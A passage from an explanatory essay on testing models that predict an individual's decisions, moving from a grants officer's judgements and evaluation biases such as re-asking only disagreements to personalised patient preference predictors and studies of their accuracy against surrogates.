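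Match is the correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the best possible one. Predictability is how well the best sum predicts the truth, and consistency is how closely the judge's answers follow their own sum. For the typical psychologist, these were 0.68, 0.46 and 0.77. Multiplying match by predictability gives an accuracy of 0.31 for the model, and multiplying that by consistency gives 0.24 for the judge. The psychologists reached 0.28, so some of their departures from the weighted sum must have reflected useful information that it missed.

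*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers; the published version (2008) covers 249. In the 2007 version, the judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the calculated accuracy of models of the judges was 0.64. The models' figure is an estimate from an equation, not the result of a test on new cases. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise and when they had to extract the relevant facts themselves, as a grants officer does. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) nevertheless concluded that models are more accurate than both experts and novices, and that earlier analyses had underestimated the models' success.

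Bootstrapping leaves the judge's biases in place. The least accurate psychologist's judgements had a correlation of 0.14 with the diagnoses, and the model of that psychologist reached only 0.16, well below the typical psychologist's correlation. A model of an officer who consistently underrates rural projects would underrate them more consistently than the officer does.

A model can also outperform a judge without resembling them. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even weighted sums with random weights could do better than human judges, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. A language model may not remove noise at all, since it can give different answers to the same file, and it also has distortions of its own.

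The tester can still use the officer as the standard by taking the officer's usual answer instead of a single decision. If the officer gives their usual answer to a case 90% of the time, the majority of three independent decisions will match it 97% of the time. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists in Goldberg's study had a similar benefit. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had left little noise for the model to remove.

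### When choices conflict with considered wishes

A person can regret even the choices they make consistently. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare social media platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each post, the impulsive self may carry the user on to the next before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. The reflective self gets value from the posts for a while, then has had enough. In the simplest version,

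net value of a visit = *n* × (*v* − *w*) − *w* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*),

where *n* is the average number of posts the reflective self wants, *v* is the value of each, *w* is the value of doing something else instead, and *p* is the chance that impulse carries the user on.

Suppose the user wants 10 posts, each worth 1.2, and spending the time it takes to read a post on something else is worth 1. If *p* is 50%, the user reads one unwanted post on average and the visit has a net value of 1. If the platform finds more compulsive posts and *p* rises to 80%, the user reads four unwanted posts on average. The average visit grows from 11 posts to 14, and its net value falls to −2. A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of satisfaction would count the change as a success until the user, foreseeing the loss, stopped visiting.

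Similarly, the officer may want to support new groups but keep funding familiar organisations because their files are quicker to read at the end of a long day.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This keeps the person as the standard, but it is an assumption they did not set out to prove. It is easier to accept for crisps than for a decision where one answer sounds more admirable. In a study described in *The Construction of Preference*, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this partly because choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for cleaner air are nobler. A grants officer who says they want to support new groups may likewise be reporting what a good officer ought to want.

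To test an officer's stated wish to fund new groups, the foundation might offer to reserve a fifth of next year's fund for them, which would leave less for the familiar organisations. Accepting that trade-off is better evidence of a considered priority than only saying that new groups matter.

### When people have adapted to poor options

A considered wish can also reflect what the person thinks is possible. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined preferences that adjust to the available options without the person noticing. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this kind of adjustment from deliberately learning to want what one can have.

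Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln. The kiln paid women less than men and did not promote them, but Jayamma did not protest. A model that perfectly predicted her answers about work could therefore advise her to accept the lower wage. Nussbaum argues that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of justice in such cases and proposes judging their situation by what they are actually able to do and be.

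The officer's case is milder. If the foundation has had little money for years, the officer may have come to see any request above £30,000 as overambitious. If the foundation's income then doubled, the officer's old refusals would be a poor guide to what it should fund. The tester can check for this by giving the officer invented applications and saying that money is plentiful. If the officer now funds the large projects, the shortage probably explains the earlier refusals. If the officer still refuses them, there may be good reasons for preferring small projects, or the officer may have adapted to the shortage so thoroughly that one exercise can't reveal it.

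Donald Bruckner defends the person's authority in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). He argues that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to tell which ones are. The foundation could follow this by explaining to the officer how years of small budgets may have shaped their view, then asking whether they still hold it. But Nussbaum's example suggests that someone's appraisal may have adapted along with the preference.

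People also change their views for ordinary reasons, such as experience. If the model will decide next year's applications, recent decisions deserve more weight.

### Which standard to use

One answer is that the person's actual decisions should remain the standard. The foundation gave the officer the authority to decide, and the officer decided with real money and answered for the decisions. They also predate the test, so nobody can adjust them to suit the model. Under any other standard, a developer could explain away each mismatch as a lapse, a bad habit or an adapted preference, and almost no result would count against the model.

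Another standard is the person's considered judgements, which exclude decisions made in bad conditions. John Rawls set out such conditions for moral judgements in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The judge should have looked carefully into the facts, have nothing to gain from the answer and feel certain of it, and the judgement should be stable. Rawls also excluded judgements reached by consciously applying a principle, since he wanted to use the judgements to test principles. For the same reason, a decision that the officer reaches by adding up the four stated criteria can't show whether those criteria describe how the officer normally decides. The best argument for this standard is that people disown decisions they made when rushed or misinformed, so a model that reproduces those decisions matches judgements the person rejects.

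In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer objected to relying on considered judgements because they may come from prejudice, outdated religious teaching or self-interest. Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs consistent with each other does not make them credible if the person had no good reason to hold them in the first place. Both objections are serious for a theory of what is right, but they matter less when the aim is to model one person, because an accurate model has to represent that person's prejudices. They matter again if the foundation treats the model's answers as good decisions.

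Where someone can check the results of a decision, those results are a third possible standard. Goldberg recommended using them wherever acceptable ones exist. In his study, a simple formula developed with the help of known diagnoses correlated at 0.44 with those diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. If the officer's aim is to fund projects that will finish on time, completion records could show that the model's choices serve this aim better than the officer's own.

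Outcomes are harder to use as a standard for grants than for diagnoses. The foundation knows how its funded projects turned out, but it never sees what the refused ones would have achieved. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that when a medical test's result influences which patients are verified, leaving out the unverified patients biases estimates of the test's accuracy. A sound decision can also turn out badly through luck, and somebody still has to decide whether finishing on time matters more than reaching the neediest people. A model that clearly beat the officer on outcomes would be a better grant-maker, but this wouldn't show that it reproduced the officer's judgement more accurately.

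The original decisions are the safest main standard for a test of personalisation because they are hardest to manipulate. The foundation can report agreement with considered judgements separately if it sets the conditions for them beforehand, for example by requiring a complete file and a second decision on another day. Outcomes belong in a separate evaluation of whether the foundation should follow the officer's policy at all.

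### Sorting the disagreements

To find out why the model and the officer disagreed, the tester asks the officer to decide the 12 files again several months later. The officer doesn't see the model's answers or their own earlier ones, since people often approve an answer just because they have been shown it. The tester also mixes in 12 randomly chosen files from the 48 on which the model and the officer agreed. Otherwise, the officer could guess that the model had disagreed with them on every file.

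The officer may answer "fund", "refuse" or "undecided". Of the 12 disagreements, the officer repeats the original decision in 5, reverses it in 4 and is undecided in 3. The tester reveals the officer's earlier decisions only after this, and asks about the reversals. In one, the officer had overlooked a second source of funding in the budget. In two, the officer has become more willing to support new groups. The officer can't explain the fourth.

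| What the officer does | Likely cause | Cases | What the foundation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the decision | Model error | 5 | Looks for a feature the cases share |
| Reverses it and finds a mistake in the original | Slip | 1 | Corrects the record |
| Reverses it and describes a new view | Changed mind | 2 | Checks whether recent decisions show the same change |
| Is undecided, or can't explain the reversal | No settled view | 4 | Leaves such cases to the officer |

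The categories are provisional. An officer who repeats a decision may be repeating a bias, and calling a decision a slip requires evidence in the file, such as the budget page the officer overlooked. The tester should also be cautious about crediting the model with foresight when an officer reverses a decision that differed from the model's. With only two possible verdicts, the new decision will always match the model's answer, whatever produced that answer.

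### Why re-asking only the disagreements flatters the model

The officer reversed four cases on which the model disagreed, but may also reverse some on which it agreed, so the four reversals alone don't justify treating the model as right and raising its score from 48 to 52 out of 60. The officer reversed 2 of the 12 agreements in the mixed pile. If the other agreements are similar, the officer would reverse about 8 of all 48. The model would then gain 4 matches and lose 8, for a score of 44.

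Let *a* be the share of cases on which the model agreed with the original decisions, *u* the share of those agreements that the officer reverses, and *v* the share of disagreements that the officer reverses. Then

score after re-asking only the disagreements = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *v*

score after re-asking everything = *a* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*) × *v*.

The first score is too high by *a* × *u*, here 0.8 × 1/6, or 8 cases in 60. Asking the officer again about only the disagreements can never lower a score, so it can raise the scores of bad predictors too. The rule that refuses every application doesn't match the officer's 18 grants. If the officer reversed a fifth of those, the rule's score would rise from 42 to about 46, even though the rule hadn't changed.

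Medical laboratories have made the same mistake with discrepant analysis, in which they compare a new test with an established one and then use a further test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. They have good reason to recheck those cases. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains that a sensitive new test may detect infections the established test misses, which a simple comparison would count as the new test's errors. But *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) shows that the method usually makes the new test look better than it is. The problem was prominent enough for the US Food and Drug Administration to convene several of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss how to collect and analyse such data.

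Hadgu (2001) also objects to the method on principle, because it lets the new test help determine which patients count as ill. Re-asking only the disagreements gives the officer's model the same influence, because its answers help determine which decisions the officer is asked to make again.

The estimate of 44 is uncertain because it relies on only 12 of the agreements. The 95% interval for the number of reversals among all 48 agreements is 2 to 21, which puts the model's score between 31 and 50. Even if the two reversals in the sample were the only ones, the score would be 50, still below 52. Re-asking the questions behind the other 36 agreements would give an exact count.

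The four reversals and the estimated eight make 12 in 60, or 20%, the same reversal rate as in the officer's earlier retest. If these reversals are mostly noise, the model should match new decisions about as often as it matched the original ones, because it learned from neither set. The scores of 48 and 44 are then both estimates of the same rate of agreement, while the score of 52 mixes old and new decisions in a way that favours the model.

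The tester can also score the model against the officer's 40 retest decisions without this bias, because nobody chose those files based on the model's answers. The new round is still worth doing to find out why the model and the officer disagree, but the main result stays at 48 out of 60.

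## Predicting for patients who can no longer answer

When the model and the grants officer disagree, the tester can show the officer the file again and ask. Doctors most need a model of a patient who can't be asked, such as one in a coma. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make their own decisions when a key one was due. Many patients have left no advance directive, a written statement of the treatment they would want, and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand.

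### Deciding as the patient would have decided

The decision then usually falls to a surrogate, most often a partner or close relative. In many countries the surrogate should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual part, which is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had been able to, and a moral part, which is the claim that the surrogate ought to follow that decision. A prediction can help only with the factual part.

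In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about which treatments they would want in various imagined situations, and would record facts such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for the estimate. It could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that gives way only to a compelling reason.

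People who have acted as surrogates seem to prefer the weaker roles for a predictor. In interviews reported in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

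Critics of the 2014 proposal objected that the typical wishes of similar people are not the patient's own. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4), a language model further trained on one patient's material. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population survey might show that most women like her would refuse it, while a model trained on her writing might indicate that she would accept it.

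The training material could include emails, social media posts, health records, answers to questions about imagined treatments, and choices in specially designed experiments. Relatives could add what they know, and the developers could start from a model already trained on population data. Earp and colleagues also wanted the P4 to predict how much say the patient would give the family, and how certain the patient was. They had not built or tested such a system.

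### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which the surrogates predicted how the patients would answer questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

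Newer figures are similar. In the studies gathered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. The evidence on whether discussion improves prediction is more mixed than the 2006 review suggests. One of the gathered studies, from 1997, found that surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Agreement in that study averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

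The 2024 proposal describes surrogates' accuracy as close to chance, which is hard to square with 68% if chance means a coin toss. A more useful comparison is with the most common answer. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, make this possible with data from 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over, who stated their own wishes and guessed their partner's. On the three medical questions:

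- 63.3% wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped in their current state of health.
- 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity and were unlikely to regain it.
- 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms.

Giving the most common answer to all three would be right about 2.2 times out of 3, while partners were right 1.9 times. The comparison is a little unfair to partners, because they could answer "don't know", which earned no point. Even so, a model could beat many partners without any information about the patient. More than 80% of the respondents felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

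### How stable the preferences are

A correct prediction can also go out of date. Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim reviewed studies that asked patients about end-of-life care more than once. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, they found that most patients' preferences stayed the same over time and through changes in health, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

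Suppose 30% of yes/no answers change between the day of a test and the day the patient loses capacity. A directive that recorded the first answers perfectly would match 70% of the later ones. If a model matched 80% of the first answers, and its mistakes were unrelated to the changes, it would match

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

or 62% of the later answers. The result would be better if many of the changes were only noise of the kind a retest detects. Asking the person again every year or two, and after any serious diagnosis, would show how fast their own answers go out of date.

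### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) is the best test on real people, though it did not use a language model. It used answers from 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to predict who would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6% in cross-validation. If about 63% of these participants wanted resuscitation, as in Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, predicting "yes" for everyone would have come within eight percentage points of the best model's accuracy.

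Two studies tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients, whose answers are computer-generated to resemble those of real patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 patients with a history of cancer and had each choose between two treatments in 48 questions. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing.

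In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, the same group had GPT-4 predict which of two kidneys each of 605 synthetic patients would accept. Accuracy was 75.5% when GPT-4 was given one of the patient's earlier choices and 80.0% when it was given five, so most of the accuracy was achieved with almost no information about the individual. A statistical formula had generated every choice from three features of the kidneys, so the study could not test whether GPT-4 overlooks influences such as fear, faith or family.

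*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives reason to doubt that examples in a prompt are enough to predict a person's choices. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions brought little or no systematic improvement in predicting how that person would allocate a kidney. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82.4% accuracy, so the examples evidently contained useful information that the language models did not use well. The decisions were about other people's treatment, so the result may not apply to choices about one's own.

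NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports the highest published figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and a prototype from the National University of Singapore. It doesn't give the number of participants or the design of the test. The figure could mean 13 matching answers out of 15 or 1,300 out of 1,500, and participants may have seen the system's suggestion before they answered.

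In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in four workshops train an AI agent to represent them in planning future care. They studied how people coped with the task and which controls they wanted, not how accurately the agent predicted. They concluded that designers need to moderate users' expectations and decide who oversees the agent and when it should be cut off.

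None of these studies tests the P4 as its proponents first described it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have yet to complete and formally test a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by Stanford's interview-based simulations and suggest "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But Stanford's 85% is a share of retest agreement, not raw accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%.

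Material about a person's life may not help much either. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reached the conclusion in its title, and Su and colleagues' hour-long interviews were also little help in predicting people's answers to dilemmas. A developer should therefore check whether years of email improve predictions beyond those from a short questionnaire about treatment.

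### What a willing person can test in advance

Earp and colleagues accept that no method can prove a prediction about an incapacitated patient to everyone's satisfaction. The patient may have left no record of what they wanted, cannot confirm the prediction now, and may die as a result of the decision. Even a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before the illness, because it has changed them.

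Waiting for patients to recover also produces a skewed sample. At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, the researcher Ahmad is preparing to test models on patient data, according to the press report *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*. He can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Patients who would have refused treatment, and whose families respected this, will rarely survive to do so. Survivors may also approve of a treatment because it worked. The researchers hope the models will be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates are.

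Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictions on people who can still answer. Researchers would give these people carefully specified scenarios and compare their answers with predictions by a P4, by their relatives and by other methods. Where possible, researchers would also include people close to losing capacity. They would use older data to predict what these people say shortly before the loss and, if they recover, afterwards.

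Suppose the grants officer, who is healthy, agrees to such a test. The officer and their partner answer the same 60 questions about the officer's treatment without seeing the model's predictions, and the officer answers them again six months later.

| Question | Can the officer help to answer it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Does the model predict the officer's answers to new scenarios? | Yes, with held-out questions and a retest |
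| Does it do better than the partner or the most common answer? | Yes, on the same questions |
| Does it depend on the officer's own records? | Yes, with a swap test |
| Do the officer's answers change with illness? | Partly, if the officer falls ill but can still answer |
| Would the officer give the same answers about a coma after living through one? | No |
| Is the prediction right on the day the doctors need it? | No |

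A hospital that uses the model has to assume that its accuracy on a healthy officer's answers carries over to an officer who is unconscious or has advanced dementia. The officer's answers are about imagined choices, which may differ from real ones, and people also disagree about whether past wishes should override present ones. The tester can look for signs that accuracy doesn't carry over by sorting the questions by how close they are to the officer's experience. If the model does well on questions about a broken hip and badly on questions about brain damage, its average score is a poor guide to its accuracy on the decisions the hospital wants it for.

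Testers also need to agree on what counts as a correct prediction. Schwan, one of the critics, asked whether the P4 should predict what the patient would actually choose or what best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer the patient's values. They give the example of someone whose morbid fear of needles made them refuse intravenous medicine, and argue that doctors should not withhold it for that reason once the person is incapacitated. But a prediction in favour of the medicine would count as wrong in a test against the person's own answers. The officer could resolve such conflicts by stating, while well, which of their fears the model should ignore.

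### Three objections and the proponents' reply

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting patients means understanding the personal reasoning behind their preferences, which takes a rich shared history with them. A record of what someone wrote and did may not contain that reasoning. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can benefit from knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment even if nobody knows exactly why. They add that a P4 could give reasons for others to assess, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition. Such an email would be useful evidence, but a model could cite it without having used it to make the prediction.

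Starke and Jox also feared that a personalised model would fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that depends on how developers train the model, and say that only tests can settle it. Columbia's digital twins give the concern some support, because they stayed closer to a generic model than to the people they represented. But they received people's records in the prompt rather than through training.

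Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, published a month after the reply, presents a dilemma. If the patient's files contain evidence of what they would want, the family can read it directly, and training a model on it only loses when and to whom the patient said it, and whether they were joking. If there is no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their context, to the family and doctors.

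The dilemma is most convincing when one clear statement settles the matter. But a patient might instead have left fifty remarks that each bear slightly on the decision, such as comments about a grandmother's nursing home or the risks of an earlier operation. Researchers could test whether a model combines these remarks better than a relative who reads them. They would give the retrieved remarks to relatives of consenting people and compare the relatives' predictions with the model's. Even if the model predicted better, that would not fully answer Marchegiani, who also requires the prediction to rest on the patient's own values, so the researchers would also need a swap test.

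Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people choose while they still can as into building predictors. An advance directive is better evidence than a prediction because the patient formed and expressed the preference. It is also an act of self-determination, which even a perfectly accurate prediction is not. They accept that a predictor may help when no directive exists.

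Earp and colleagues agree that a recent directive covering the exact situation would be ideal, but point out that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write one. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that advance care planning makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge this mixed record and see it as a reason to build better planning tools.

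Other commentators suggest that a P4 could draft the directive and the patient could correct and approve it while still well, which might satisfy both sides. The patient's approval would make the directive a decision rather than a prediction. But because of choice blindness, the patient might not notice the model's mistakes and could approve them as official wishes. The patient should therefore answer the most serious questions before seeing the draft.
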